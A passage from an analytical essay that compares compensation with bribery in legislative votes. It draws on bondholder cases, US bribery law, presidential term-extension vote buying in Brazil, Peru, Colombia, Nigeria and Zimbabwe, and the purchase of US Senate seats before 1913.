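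Lord Justice Lloyd (2013), in *Azevedo & Anor v Imcopa Importacao, Exportacao E Industria De Oleos Ltd*, rejected the claim because every holder could have had the money by voting yes and the company had disclosed the terms to all of them. He also thought the company had a practical reason to pay only those who voted, since apathy could have kept turnout below the required 75%. Fewer than 65% had taken part in an earlier vote that did not have this requirement.

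Another English judge had ruled against a harsher offer the year before. The bank in *Assénagon* asked bondholders to swap their bonds for new ones and, as part of the swap, to vote to cancel the bonds of everyone who refused, who would receive only a nominal sum. Suppose the old bonds would be worth 40 if everybody refused, and the new ones are worth 20. A holder who expects the others to accept will take the 20, because refusing would leave him with almost nothing. The judge found this oppressive to the minority and contrary to the trust deed, which set out the bondholders' rights, as Edwin Coe's *Exit consents determined as unlawful for bondholders opening compensation claims* explains. A Delaware court had allowed a similar coercive offer in 1986, but that one removed protections from the old bonds instead of cancelling them.

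Both English offers were public and open to every bondholder, so openness alone doesn't make an offer fair. The consequences for those who refuse also matter. The Imcopa judgment leaves room for claims of unfairness between groups of holders, according to Clifford Chance's *Consent fees and noteholder meetings* (2013).

A larger obstacle to applying the Imcopa rule to a parliament is that bondholders vote on their own money and legislators do not. If a president publicly offered a million dollars to every legislator who voted for her amendment, the offer would be open to all of them and fully disclosed, but it would still be a bribe. A better test for legislators is whether they receive the same benefit however they vote. The Irish borough money passes, since Downshire received it after fighting the Union, and so do the £20 million and Zimbabwe's seven-year terms, but the jobs of 1865 fail.

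Publicity gives voters and rivals a chance to respond before the vote. An act of parliament set out the payments to Irish borough owners, while the secret fund required false accounts. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* shows that Britain kept registers of its payments to slave owners, with claimants' names and the amounts. Legislators can still publish an amendment lengthening their own terms months before they vote on it, so publicity alone cannot prevent self-dealing.

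### Matching the loss

Compensation should not exceed the loss, but the kind of loss also matters. Paying for an outcome cost compensates someone for what the reform does to him. A legislator's voting cost comes from his conscience and his constituents, which are supposed to restrain him, so a buyer who covers that cost is buying his vote even if she pays him no more than he loses. A Democrat who gave up his standing at home in 1865 may have got a job whose salary was worth about as much, but the job still bought his vote. A longer term can fail even the first test, because a member who likes the change has no loss to make up.

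The 1833 payment to slave owners raises the harder question of whose losses count. The Bishop of Exeter and three partners received £12,700 for 665 enslaved people, or about £19 per enslaved person. Under the law at the time, the owners were losing property. But if the baseline is what the enslaved people were owed, the owners were giving up something they had no right to hold, and the money should have gone to the people they had enslaved.

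Wicksell's theory cannot distinguish compensation from bribery because it starts from whatever people already have. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso 2026) shows that Wicksell saw this problem. He required a just distribution before consent, and wrote that it would be "absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole". But the rich would veto any redistribution that made them worse off, so the consent rule cannot produce the fair starting point it needs.

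Compensation can still be defended as a way to end slavery sooner. About 60,000 enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica in 1831–32, and reports of the brutal response led to calls in the Commons for immediate emancipation. But the defence holds only if Parliament could not have abolished slavery without paying. By 1833 more than 200 MPs had pledged to support immediate abolition, and electoral reform had removed most of the boroughs where planters placed their allies. Viscount Howick, a junior minister, had dismissed the owners' claims and drawn up his own plan before he resigned. Parliament may therefore have paid the owners more than their remaining power justified.

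### Whose money it is

Wicksell wanted the people who benefit from a service to pay for it, as they do in the chimney example. Payments from public money can break that rule. If the government pays Carol 100 for a loss of 100 but raises her taxes by 30 to fund such payments, she still loses 30. A government can also offer posts, as Lincoln's did, that cost the president nothing personally.

The source of a payment helps to show who finally bears the cost, but it does not separate a bribe from compensation. A private buyer saves taxpayers the expense, but the payment can still be a bribe, as with Dal Bó's developer, who spends only pennies of her own money. Public funding does not make a payment a bribe either. Germany's payments to its states in 2025, for example, moved public money into public budgets.

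### Where the law draws the line

US federal law treats bribery as an exchange, so a prosecutor must show that the official took something of value in return for an official act. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), which concerned a West Virginia legislator, the Supreme Court held that taking a campaign contribution is extortion only if it is given in return for an explicit promise. This makes it much harder to prosecute a donor and a legislator who have only an unspoken understanding.

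*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) narrowed what counts as an official act. A businessman had given Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, and his wife loans and gifts worth over $175,000 while seeking state help with a dietary supplement. The Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction, ruling that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not an official act by itself. Voting on an amendment clearly is, and so is pressing another official to perform an official act. The ruling therefore gives more protection to someone who sells introductions to undecided members than to the members themselves.

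In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the federal bribery law for state and local officials covers payments agreed beforehand, but not rewards given afterwards without a prior agreement. The case involved an Indiana mayor who received $13,000 from a company after his city bought its trucks. State law may still forbid such rewards, and a separate federal law forbids them for members of Congress. This gap in the bribery law helps a buyer known for rewarding legislators who support her, because she need not promise anything to a state legislator who already knows her reputation.

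Legislative immunity makes bribery harder to prove. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for their legislative acts. In *United States v. Brewster* (1972), the Supreme Court held that taking a bribe is not a legislative act, so prosecutors can charge a member for promising his vote in exchange for a bribe. Under *United States v. Helstoski* (1979), they cannot use his past votes as evidence that he kept the promise.

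Many bribery laws cover more than money. Alabama's constitution bars a legislator from accepting an office, an appointment or a job for his vote or for withholding it (Justia's *Section 79*). Under that wording, the jobs of 1865 would be bribes if members had accepted them in return for their votes.

A few states also criminalise vote trading between legislators. In Wisconsin it is a felony to trade a vote on one measure for a vote on another, or for the governor's agreement to sign a bill or make an appointment. The maximum penalty is three and a half years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Wisconsin's Prohibition on Logrolling*. This law forbids deals like the railway's offer to Ashley. Members may still bargain over changes to a single measure, so a package like Argentina's would be legal. In effect, the law encourages legislators to put their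 deals in the text of a bill, where everyone can read them. As of 2015, no court or attorney general had formally interpreted the law.

Wyoming's constitution treats logrolling, in which legislators trade votes, as bribery and punishes it with expulsion and a lifetime ban from the legislature. Lubnau (2024) recounts in *Explaining The Legislature* that the Speaker cut off a member who accused a colleague of logrolling on the House floor in 2024.

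Federal judges have been more tolerant. In 2008, Rod Blagojevich, then governor of Illinois, tried to trade an appointment to a US Senate seat for something he wanted. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that asking for a cabinet post was ordinary political trading, but asking for money or a private job was a crime. On that reasoning, trading a government post for a vote is closer to a logroll than to a bribe, which is the opposite of Alabama's rule.

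### Which tests hold up

| Payment | Goes to those who lose | Public before the vote | Same however a member votes | Covers a loss from the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish borough money | Owners only | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a borough was property |
| Slave owners, 1833 | Owners only | Yes | Yes | Only if owners had a valid claim |
| Jobs for Democrats, 1865 | No | No | No | No |
| Longer terms for sitting members | No | Yes | Yes | No |
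| Imcopa's bondholders | Yes | Yes | No | In part |

All four tests are useful to legislators, but none is enough alone. Payments that depend on a member's vote are the easiest to identify, and bribery law is designed to catch them. Banning them is not enough, because the longer terms pass the two tests that lawyers can check most easily and fail the other two. Bribery law can't reach the longer terms because the benefit is in the amendment itself. One remedy is to delay the benefit, as the 27th Amendment does by letting a change in congressional pay take effect only after the next House election. Starting the longer terms after the next election would remove most of the benefit to the members voting on them without weakening the arguments for the reform.

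Whether the payments to Irish borough owners were compensation or bribery remains disputed, because the answer depends on whether a seat in parliament could be anyone's property. Most people would now say that it could not, but some owners had bought their seats and would have lost them for nothing if they had not been paid. The same defence fails for the 1833 payments to slave owners, because they claimed other people as property.

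The Thirteenth Amendment is the hardest case for anyone who thinks bribery is always wrong. The jobs offered for votes fail every test of compensation, yet they may have helped to end slavery. Defenders of the deal can argue that slave owners had no claim worth respecting and that enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no vote in the House. But these arguments only defend bribery in a good cause, and people buying votes for a bad cause could also claim that their cause justifies it.

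## Paid votes to keep presidents in office

Carlos Menem got his second term in Argentina by conceding clauses that were public. Other presidents, or people acting for them, have been accused of secretly paying legislators to get around a term limit. The evidence is strongest in Peru, where the buyer filmed his own payments, and in Colombia, where a seller confessed and courts convicted the buyers. In Brazil, there are recordings that the speakers later disowned. The evidence for Nigeria and Zimbabwe is mostly allegations, though a donor in Zimbabwe announced some gifts himself.

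### Brazil, 1997

Brazil's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, and Fernando Henrique Cardoso's supporters wanted to lift the ban before the 1998 election. An amendment needs three-fifths of each chamber, which is 49 senators (Correio Braziliense, 2025) and 308 of the 513 deputies (Correio Braziliense, *Lira banca votação da PEC dos Precatórios*, 2021). In January 1997 the Chamber of Deputies approved re-election by 336 votes to 17.

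That May, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published secret recordings in which deputies from Acre, a small state in the Amazon, talked of getting R$200,000 each for their votes. In a poll archived by CESOP at the University of Campinas, 71% of respondents had heard about the affair.

Two of the deputies, Ronivon Santiago and João Maia, resigned, and the Chamber cleared the others. Eight years later, after Acre's voters had elected him to Congress again, Santiago denied everything before a congressional inquiry (Congresso Nacional, *Ata da 32ª Reunião*, 2005). He said that nobody had offered him anything and that he had voted yes after consulting his voters. According to him, his enemies had spliced together recordings of months of joking at barbecues and domino tables, and he had resigned only because his colleagues would have expelled him.

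No court has established that the money changed hands. The Acre votes did not decide the result, since the amendment would have passed with 20 votes to spare even if all eight of the state's deputies had voted no. Perhaps the deputies were boasting, or somebody was buying extra votes to be safe, or the Acre payments were part of a larger purchase that nobody uncovered. The amendment took effect on 4 June, less than a month after the recordings appeared, and Cardoso won a second term.

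### Peru, 2000

Alberto Fujimori ran for a third term as president of Peru in 2000, although the term limit had not been amended. Congress had passed a law in 1996 that left his first term out of the count, and the judges on the National Elections Board allowed his candidacy. At least two of the judges were taking money from Vladimiro Montesinos, who headed the intelligence service. Montesinos kept receipts, made the people he bribed sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to list the prices he paid.

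Fujimori won an election widely regarded as rigged, but his party took only 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and another five to stay in their own parties as informers. McMillan and Zoido use Groseclose and Snyder's theory to explain why he bought two more defectors than a majority required, which was so that no single defector could demand more money by threatening to leave.

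Each defector signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a promise on congressional notepaper. Montesinos paid by the month, which gave the defectors a reason to stay loyal. He also haggled over the amounts, and one congressman got 20,000 after saying he could do nothing with 5,000 because he spent that in a week.

| Who was paid | Typical monthly price | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
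| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, a rough estimate |
| Main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

A congressman's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. The owners of television channels were richer, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them, although many were deep in debt. McMillan and Zoido think two other things mattered more.

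Montesinos could replace a congressman who asked too much, because he needed only ten of the 69 in opposition. He needed every television channel, though, because a single one he had not bought could broadcast the story of the bribes to the whole country. Each channel was in effect a blocking minority, and its owner could charge for that power.

A citizen who learns of a crime in government has little reason to protest alone, but when millions see it on television, each knows that the others know, and protest becomes worth the risk. Opposition politicians and judges also depend on publicity for much of their power.

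Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down $19 million. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, without which he could not legally own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to other shareholders. Foreign governments and the Peruvian bishops protested, so Montesinos could not use this method often.

Congress would have been cheap to buy even under a stricter voting rule. Amending Peru's constitution without a referendum requires more than two-thirds of Congress, or 81 votes, in two successive sessions. Fujimori's party would have needed 30 defectors instead of ten. At the average price Montesinos paid, they would have cost less than $750,000 a month, a quarter of what he spent on television. The 30th defector would probably have asked for more than the average, but the average price would have had to quadruple for the total to match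 the television spending.

Montesinos's vote-buying scheme collapsed in September 2000, after his bookkeeper stole a video of him handing $15,000 to a congressman, Alberto Kouri, and two opposition members showed it to the press. Channel N, a cable station with a few tens of thousands of subscribers, played it repeatedly. Montesinos had never bribed that station, either because he thought it too small to matter or because its owners would not sell. The other channels soon stopped cooperating with him. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

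A film alone might not have forced the president out. Growth had also slowed, and the election had already brought protesters onto the streets. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma stayed in office after an opposition politician released tapes of him ordering officials to interfere with a presidential election.

### Colombia, 2004

Constitutional amendments in Colombia do not need a supermajority. They go through eight debates over two sessions of Congress, and in the first session a majority of the members present is enough. In June 2004 an amendment to let President Álvaro Uribe run for re-election reached a House committee of 35. According to the trial judgment, Corte Suprema de Justicia's *SP4250-2015* (2015), 18 members had signed a motion to shelve it, which left the government one vote short.

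The government tried to win over two of the 18, Yidis Medina and Teodolindo Avendaño. Both were temporary replacements for elected members, so they had less of a career to protect than most. Over two days, senior officials offered Medina control of appointments, including notary offices, the directorship of a clinic and a job for a friend. Diego Palacio, the minister for social protection, offered Avendaño a notary office and contracts for his daughter-in-law.

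Medina voted against shelving the bill, and Avendaño slipped out of the room before the vote. The motion failed by 18 to 16. Avendaño's absence widened the margin by one vote, but the motion would have failed even if he had stayed and voted for it.

People who got jobs on Medina's recommendation signed promissory notes in her favour, according to the appeal judgment, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *SP2641-2024* (2024).

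At first Medina said she had changed her mind because the government promised more investment in her region, and in 2005 the Supreme Court declined to open a formal case on that basis. But in August 2004 she had recorded an interview about the offers with the journalist Daniel Coronell, who agreed to keep it secret unless somebody attacked her, the government broke its promises or she decided to speak. She went public in 2008 after the officials failed to deliver the notary offices, according to Colombia Reports, and the recording aired that April.

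Medina confessed, and the court sentenced her to almost four years in prison. Avendaño got eight years for bribery and illicit enrichment. In 2015 the court gave Palacio and the former interior minister, Sabas Pretelt, 80 months each, and gave Alberto Velásquez, who had run the president's office, 60 months. El Heraldo's *No le ofrecí nada a Yidis Medina* (2013) reported that Pretelt had told the court he offered nothing and that Medina had already announced her support. The judges did not believe him, partly because official records showed that the people Medina named had got the posts. They upheld all three convictions in September 2024. They also said they had no power to decide whether Uribe took part.

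### Nigeria, 2006

In 2006 Nigeria's National Assembly debated a long list of constitutional changes, one of which would have let President Olusegun Obasanjo seek a third four-year term. That change needed the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house (73 of 109 senators and 240 of 360 representatives), and then the approval of 24 of the 36 state assemblies.

Opponents alleged that the amendment's backers were offering legislators about 50 million naira (roughly $390,000) each. No court has confirmed the allegation, and Obasanjo has always denied wanting a third term. On 16 May the Senate rejected the whole bill by voice vote, and he left office the following year.

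Vice-President Atiku Abubakar, who wanted the presidency himself, campaigned against Obasanjo's third-term bill, as did several state governors. These opponents had means of their own, so if anyone was buying votes, either side could plausibly have done so. Senators also had to consider which camp would control nominations in 2007. A private station, AIT, carried the debate live, so senators had to explain themselves to the country before they voted. Two days before the Senate's decision, security agents raided the station and took the tape of a documentary about the third-term plan.

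### Zimbabwe, 2026

Voters denied ZANU-PF a two-thirds majority in 2023. Sengezo Tshabangu then declared himself interim secretary-general of the main opposition party, the Citizens Coalition for Change (CCC), and used the party's power to recall its own members from Parliament. ZANU-PF regained its two-thirds majority by winning nearly every by-election that followed, according to the political scientist Dendere (2026) in *With term limits now off the table, Zimbabwe must fight corruption from within*. Members aligned with Tshabangu filled other vacancies.

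The official record of the Assembly's June vote, Parliament of Zimbabwe (2026), lists the members on each side. ZANU-PF members cast 181 of the 216 yes votes and CCC members the other 35, according to *Bulawayo North MP only city legislator to reject CAB3*, a report by the Zimbabwean news organisation CITE. ZANU-PF's votes that day were six short of the 187 needed.

CITE also lists ten ZANU-PF members who missed the vote, four of them on official business. If all ten had attended and voted yes, the party would have reached 191 without any opposition votes. The 35 opposition votes were therefore decisive only because of those absences, and party managers who could count on the 35 had less need to summon everyone. A critic could still argue that the recalls were decisive, because without the recalls ZANU-PF would have needed votes from opponents elected by voters.

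The best-documented gifts came from Wicknell Chivayo, a businessman close to President Emmerson Mnangagwa. NewsDay's *Outcry over Chivayo’s US$3,6m ‘bribe” for MPs* reported that in April, weeks before the debate, he announced a donation of $3.6 million to Parliament, $10,000 for each of its 360 members. He described it as money for constituency projects. It was for every member, so it did not depend on how anyone voted.

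His later gifts did reward support. Remigious Matangira of ZANU-PF and Samantha Mureyani of the CCC, who both voted yes, each got a new Toyota Fortuner and $50,000, according to CITE's *MPs under fire for luxury gifts as bribery concerns grow over CAB3*. Mureyani reportedly got another $50,000 for constituency projects, though she represents no constituency.

Chivayo did not deny rewarding them, but said they had declared their support before he gave them anything, and asked, "where is the problem?" Even if that is true, other members could see before the vote that support might be rewarded. Parliament's code of conduct forbids members from promoting any matter in return for payment and requires them to declare gifts worth more than $4,500. Temba Mliswa, a former MP who backed the amendment, also condemned the gifts.

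The broadest accusation has the least support. Prince Dubeko Sibanda, a former CCC member, said in a statement published by OpenParly that all 216 who voted yes had received $30,000 each, with $10,000 paid in advance and the rest handed over afterwards in a room at Parliament. He offered no proof in it. The payments would total almost $6.5 million. NewsDay's *Bribes rock Mnangagwa term extension plot* quoted unnamed sources who put the payments to some CCC legislators at up to $10,000.

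The open vote would have let a buyer check how sellers voted, but it also let the public see. Beforehand, a commentator on OpenParly pointed out that opposition members who had enjoyed the government's favours would not be able to hide. All 35 voted yes anyway. Members who owed their seats to Tshabangu had fewer voters of their own to fear. Their re-election was also doubtful, so the clause that kept them in Parliament until 2030 was probably worth more to them than to a member with a safe seat.

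Police and unidentified armed men also threatened and beat opponents of the bill, some of them at the public hearings on it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President’s Term* (2026). Mnangagwa signed the bill on 7 July.

### What a vote cost, and what it bought

Colombian officials paid for votes with posts, so those votes have no cash price. The table compares the other reported prices with output per person, except in Zimbabwe, where about 60% of people live on less than $3 a day. It also shows what a whole majority would cost at each price, beside a sum the government had access to.

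| Country | Evidence for the price | Price per member | In years of income | Cost of the votes | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Recordings, later disowned | R$200,000 | About 35 | R$62 million for 308 deputies | R$3.3 billion from selling control of the mining company Vale in May 1997 |
| Peru | Receipts, films, testimony | $5,000 to $20,000 a month | 30 to 120, every year | Under $300,000 a month | $8–9 million a month reaching the intelligence service |
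| Nigeria | Allegation | About $390,000 | Over 200 | About $120 million for both houses | Roughly one day's oil exports |
| Zimbabwe | Allegation | $30,000 | At least 27 | $6.5 million for 216 members | A $60 million contract for Covid-19 supplies, given to a firm new to medicines |

These sums would be life-changing for a legislator but tiny relative to a government's budget. If the alleged prices are roughly right, a president with control of the state could have afforded a two-thirds majority in any of the four countries. The alleged price was highest in Nigeria, but cost does not explain the failure there. The comparison is limited because a president cannot spend all the proceeds of a privatisation or an oil boom on bribes without other people noticing. Montesinos avoided this problem by using a secret budget that Congress did not supervise.

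### What the threshold changed

If a bare majority of 141 had been enough in Zimbabwe's Assembly, ZANU-PF could have passed the amendment alone with 40 votes to spare. The two-thirds rule made the party depend on the recalls, on almost full attendance or on members from the other side. Brazil required only three-fifths. Under a two-thirds rule, the amendment there would have needed 342 votes in the Chamber, and the 336 yes votes, including those of Acre's deputies, would have fallen six short. Under the same rule, Colombia's committee would have needed 24 votes, and the government would have had to win over seven members, not one, in two days.

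Buying more votes also raises the risk of exposure, because any seller can reveal the deal. If each seller independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the risk is 30% with seven sellers and 79% with the 30 whom Fujimori would have needed. A higher threshold can therefore deter a buyer who could easily afford the votes, but only if the buyer fears exposure, as Montesinos did, unlike Chivayo, who announced his gifts himself.

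Nigeria's supermajority rule helped the bill's opponents, who needed only 37 senators to block it instead of the 55 they would have needed under a simple majority rule. The voice vote left no tally, so it is unknown whether they had 55.

Zimbabwe's government tried harder to avoid a referendum than to avoid the two-thirds rule. Section 328(7) of the constitution stops an office-holder from benefiting from a longer term, and changing that section requires a referendum. The drafters left it unchanged and wrote that the new term applies to the sitting president "notwithstanding" it. Nqobani Nyathi, a Zimbabwean lawyer who explains this on I-CONnect, considers it a disguised amendment. The justice minister has argued that the two-term limit still stands.

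### After the deals came out

In each of the three older cases where the president got the votes, an insider exposed the deal, or seemed to: a person who had recorded the deputies in Brazil, Montesinos's bookkeeper in Peru, and a legislator in Colombia who had sold a vote and not been paid. Each time, the news came out after the vote. In Peru, it brought down the president within weeks. In Colombia, former ministers went to prison as a result, but the amendment stayed in force because the Constitutional Court declined to reopen its earlier ruling that the change was valid. Colombia's Congress abolished re-election in 2015, after Uribe and his successor had each won two terms.

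In Zimbabwe the gifts were public before the vote. According to ZimLive, one citizen asked a court to halt the bill, strike out the votes of members who had taken rewards for supporting it, and order a new vote only after an inquiry by Parliament. The bill still became law. Changing the result this way would also have required proof against many more members than the two to whom Chivayo reportedly gave cars, because the amendment had 29 votes to spare.

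## Senate seats bought from US state legislatures

Until 1913, state legislatures chose US senators by simple majority, and rich men sometimes paid for the votes. The United States dealt with this through a constitutional amendment that let ordinary voters choose senators instead. After the scandals in Peru and Colombia, by contrast, legislators kept the power to decide the matters on which they had sold their votes.

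### How a legislature chose a senator

*The Election of Senators* (Haynes 1906) reprints the standard procedure that Congress set in 1866. Each house of the legislature first voted separately, and a candidate with a majority in both won the seat. If no candidate did, the two houses met together at noon the next day and had to ballot at least once a day until someone won a majority or the session ended.

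State legislators voted aloud. Some senators wanted a secret ballot, and Senator Saulsbury of Delaware warned that an open vote would expose a legislator to people he owed money to. Others replied that constituents had a right to know how their representative voted, and their view prevailed.

The real decision usually came earlier, in a caucus of one party's legislators. Anyone who took part was expected to back the caucus's choice, as Karol (2015) explains in a review of the main modern book on these elections. Suppose a party holds 55 of 100 seats. A candidate needs 28 votes to win its caucus, and the party's 55 votes then give him the seat. But if ten members of the losing faction refuse to back him, he has only 45 votes and needs six of those ten. Because members of the other party rarely help, any five members of his own party can keep the seat empty. They can set their price by how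 badly he wants the seat, even if they hardly object to him.

Small parties could have the same effect. In 1893 the new Populist party kept both major parties short of a majority on the joint ballot in six states, according to Argersinger's *Great Conspiracies, Stealing Seats, and Anarchy*. Schiller and Stewart (2020) found that nearly 30% of the elections from 1871 to 1913 went to a joint session, and that one took 209 ballots. Haynes counts 14 seats that legislatures in ten states failed to fill during their sessions between 1891 and 1905. Delaware had no senators from 1901 to 1903.

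Higher thresholds made deadlock worse. In Nebraska in 1901 the Republican caucus required 76 of its 84 votes for a nomination, so nine members could block one, and the legislature took 72 days to fill two seats. Oregon's constitution required two-thirds of a house's members to be present before that house could organise. In 1897 enough members stayed away to prevent a Senate election they expected to go against them. The lower house never organised, the legislature passed no laws, and the state had to pay its bills for over a year with warrants at 8% interest.

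More than two-thirds of legislators also served only one term, usually of two years, according to *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* (Schiller and Stewart, 2013). Most therefore had little reason to fear how voters would react if they sold their votes, which a deadlock could make very valuable.

### William Clark in Montana

In 1899 two mine owners, William A. Clark and W. G. Conrad, reportedly spent over $1 million between them (about $28 million in 2012 money) competing for a Montana Senate seat. The legislature voted at noon and heard evidence of bribery in the early afternoon. One legislator testified that he had handed out $200,000 for Clark. The price of a vote reached $30,000, and the bribes came to an estimated $431,000, according to the Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 290*.

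Clark won after 17 days. He freely admitted spending several hundred thousand dollars to elect friendly legislators but denied any bribery, and a grand jury refused to indict him, according to the biography *William Andrews Clark*. He denied the charges again under oath before a US Senate committee in February 1900.

Under an 1879 precedent, the committee could overturn an election only with proof that the winner had bribed legislators himself, that he had approved of others doing so, or that bribes had changed enough votes to affect the result. Clark had a majority of 15, so he would have lost if eight of his supporters had voted for someone else. The committee found that he had obtained more than eight votes corruptly. A buyer who could not be personally linked to the bribes was therefore safer with a large majority, because investigators had to prove more of them.

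Clark resigned on 15 May 1900, before the Senate could vote on the committee's unanimous report. His allies had tricked Montana's governor into leaving the state, and in his absence the lieutenant governor, a friend of Clark's, appointed Clark to the vacancy. Clark never took up the appointment, but a new legislature elected him in 1901 and he served a full six-year term, according to Voteview's *CLARK, William Andrews (1839-1925)*. In 1903 another copper company got a law it wanted from Montana by shutting down its operations, without having to buy a majority.

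### William Lorimer in Illinois

In 1909 William Lorimer, a Chicago Republican, won a deadlocked Senate election in the Illinois legislature with votes from both parties. A year later the Chicago Tribune reported that four legislators had taken bribes to switch to him, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Seventeenth Amendment*. One member said he had received $1,000 for his vote. Several others then said they had received money from a "jackpot", a fund for influencing decisions in the legislature, according to the blog American Inquiry.

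That $1,000 was a thirtieth of the top price in Montana. One likely reason is that Clark was bidding against another rich man, while nobody is known to have bid against Lorimer. The comparison is rough because it uses the highest price reported in Montana but only a single confession from Illinois.

The US Senate investigated and let Lorimer keep his seat by 46 votes to 40. The Illinois Senate then held its own hearings. NBC Chicago's *The 12 Most Corrupt Public Officials In Illinois History* reports that Charles Funk, an executive at the farm machinery company International Harvester, testified that a man named Hines had asked him to contribute to the jackpot, which he described as a fund for Lorimer. A second US Senate committee also cleared Lorimer, according to WBEZ, but by then his own party found him an embarrassment. Former president Theodore Roosevelt refused to attend a party fundraiser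 until the organisers withdrew Lorimer's invitation, and the vice president publicly asked Lorimer to resign.

On 13 July 1912 the Senate voted 55 to 28 that "corrupt methods and practices were employed" in Lorimer's election and that the election was invalid. This took only a simple majority. Many accounts call it an expulsion, but expelling him would have taken two-thirds of the 83 votes, or 56, one more than were cast against him.

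### How common bribery was

Proven bribery was rare. The Center for the Study of Federalism counts seven proven cases of corruption among the 1,180 senators elected from 1789 to 1909, or about 0.6%. Haynes lists ten senators whose elections the Senate examined for bribery up to 1900, nine of them after 1871.

These figures are a minimum. The Senate could not investigate bribes paid for losing candidates or in deadlocks that ended without a winner, and Haynes thought some of the worst corruption had occurred in such contests. It was also reluctant to investigate its own members. In 1886 two Ohio congressmen offered evidence that ten legislators, enough to decide the result, had corruptly changed their votes to elect Henry Payne. The Senate voted 44 to 17 not to investigate.

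Money could also help a candidate without anyone selling a vote. Haynes reports that, in the opinion of a group of close observers, about one in three senators of his time owed his seat to his wealth, to the favour of large corporations or to political manipulation.

Schiller and Stewart collected the roll-call votes from 752 elections between 1871 and 1913. In 98% of them, the winner came from the party with a majority in the legislature. Money could therefore influence which of the majority party's candidates won a seat, but it seldom decided which party won it. They still describe bribery as frequent, and attribute the opportunity for it to divisions within parties. When a caucus broke down and members could not agree on the first ballot, that "created a big opportunity for corruption", Schiller told Coelho (2013). Deadlocked factions often settled on a compromise candidate, and the minority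 party rarely joined a faction of the majority as Illinois Democrats did for Lorimer.

If this explanation is right, punishing bribery would have left the main weakness in place, because a few members of a divided majority party could still have held up an election. Raising the threshold would have given even more members that power. Letting the candidate with the most votes win, even without a majority, would have ended most deadlocks but also let a candidate win by buying fewer votes. Reformers instead wanted to take the choice away from legislators.

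### Persuading the Senate

A member of the House first proposed the direct election of senators in 1826. The House approved an amendment for it five times between 1893 and 1902, including by 240 votes to 15 in 1900, but the Senate never voted on any of them. An amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, whose members all owed their seats to election by state legislatures.

One of the two ways state legislatures worked around the Senate was to let voters name the senator they wanted. In an early advisory poll in Nebraska, Senator Charles Van Wyck won 46,110 of the 50,448 votes, but the legislature replaced him anyway. Oregon added a pledge by candidates for the legislature to elect the people's choice, as Hendricks describes in *The Effect of the Direct Primary Upon Senatorial Elections in Oregon, 1900—1909*. By the last years before the Seventeenth Amendment, a majority of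 states had primaries or advisory votes for the Senate.

Senators from these states already had to win over voters, so they had little to lose from the amendment, and opposing it could turn those voters against them. In 1911 they helped pass the resolution of Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

The other way was to threaten a constitutional convention, which could have proposed direct election, or anything else, without the Senate's approval. From 1899, states increasingly applied for a convention instead of asking Congress to propose the amendment. By 1911, 31 of the 32 states required had applied, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Oregon Permits Voters To Designate Whom They Want As Senator*. Senators who expected direct election to come anyway had little to gain by voting against it.

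The Lorimer scandal added public pressure for the Seventeenth Amendment. More than two-thirds of the Senate approved it in 1911, with Lorimer voting no. The House passed it in 1912, and three-quarters of the states had ratified it by April 1913.

The state legislatures ratified the loss of their own power to elect senators, and nobody had to compensate them, whereas the British government had paid Irish borough owners. Many legislators saw Senate elections as a burden. In 1903, after 21 ballots had failed to elect a senator, Washington's legislature resolved to vote twice a day and then "endeavor to do some other business of the State". Most members also served only one term, so few could expect to take part in many Senate elections.

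### What direct election changed

The Seventeenth Amendment ended the sale of Senate seats by legislatures. Governors can still fill vacancies temporarily if state law allows it, and Governor Rod Blagojevich of Illinois tried to profit from that power in 2008.

Whether it produced better senators is less clear. Studies that Karol summarises find that after 1913 senators' votes matched their voters' preferences more closely, and that senators voted less strictly with their party as their terms neared an end. But the states introduced primaries and other reforms in the same years, so comparing the periods before and after 1913 cannot isolate the amendment's effect. Schiller and Stewart accept that senators moved towards the centre at first. They add that the gap between the parties has widened since the late 1970s and by 2012 was as large as it had been under the old system. They also compare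 other features of the two systems:

| | Chosen by legislatures, 1871–1913 | Chosen by voters |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents re-elected | 70% | 91% in 2012 |
| Bills introduced per senator, ten states | 76 | 35 since 1993 |
| Committees per senator, ten states | 6 | 4 since 1993 |
| Spending per seat, 2012 dollars | $12.6 million | About $35 million in 2012 |

They conclude that the amendment failed to deliver what reformers had promised, but the table is weak evidence for that. Much of the difference in bills comes from private pension bills that were common in the earlier period, and the Senate has since cut the number of committees. The early spending figure averages only three elections, including the Montana contest of 1899, so it probably overstates what an ordinary seat cost, which would mean spending has risen by even more than the table suggests.

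The former senator George Edmunds had predicted in *Should Senators Be Elected by the People* that corruption would be worse in popular elections. Large sums did go into campaigns. In Pennsylvania's 1926 Republican primary, the Senate candidate William Vare and his ally for governor spent about $785,000 between them, according to the U.S. Senate. In Illinois that year, Frank Smith, who chaired the state commission that regulated utilities, was accused of spending $400,000 to win his primary. The utility owner Samuel Insull allegedly gave $125,000 to his campaign. The Senate refused to seat either Vare or Smith.

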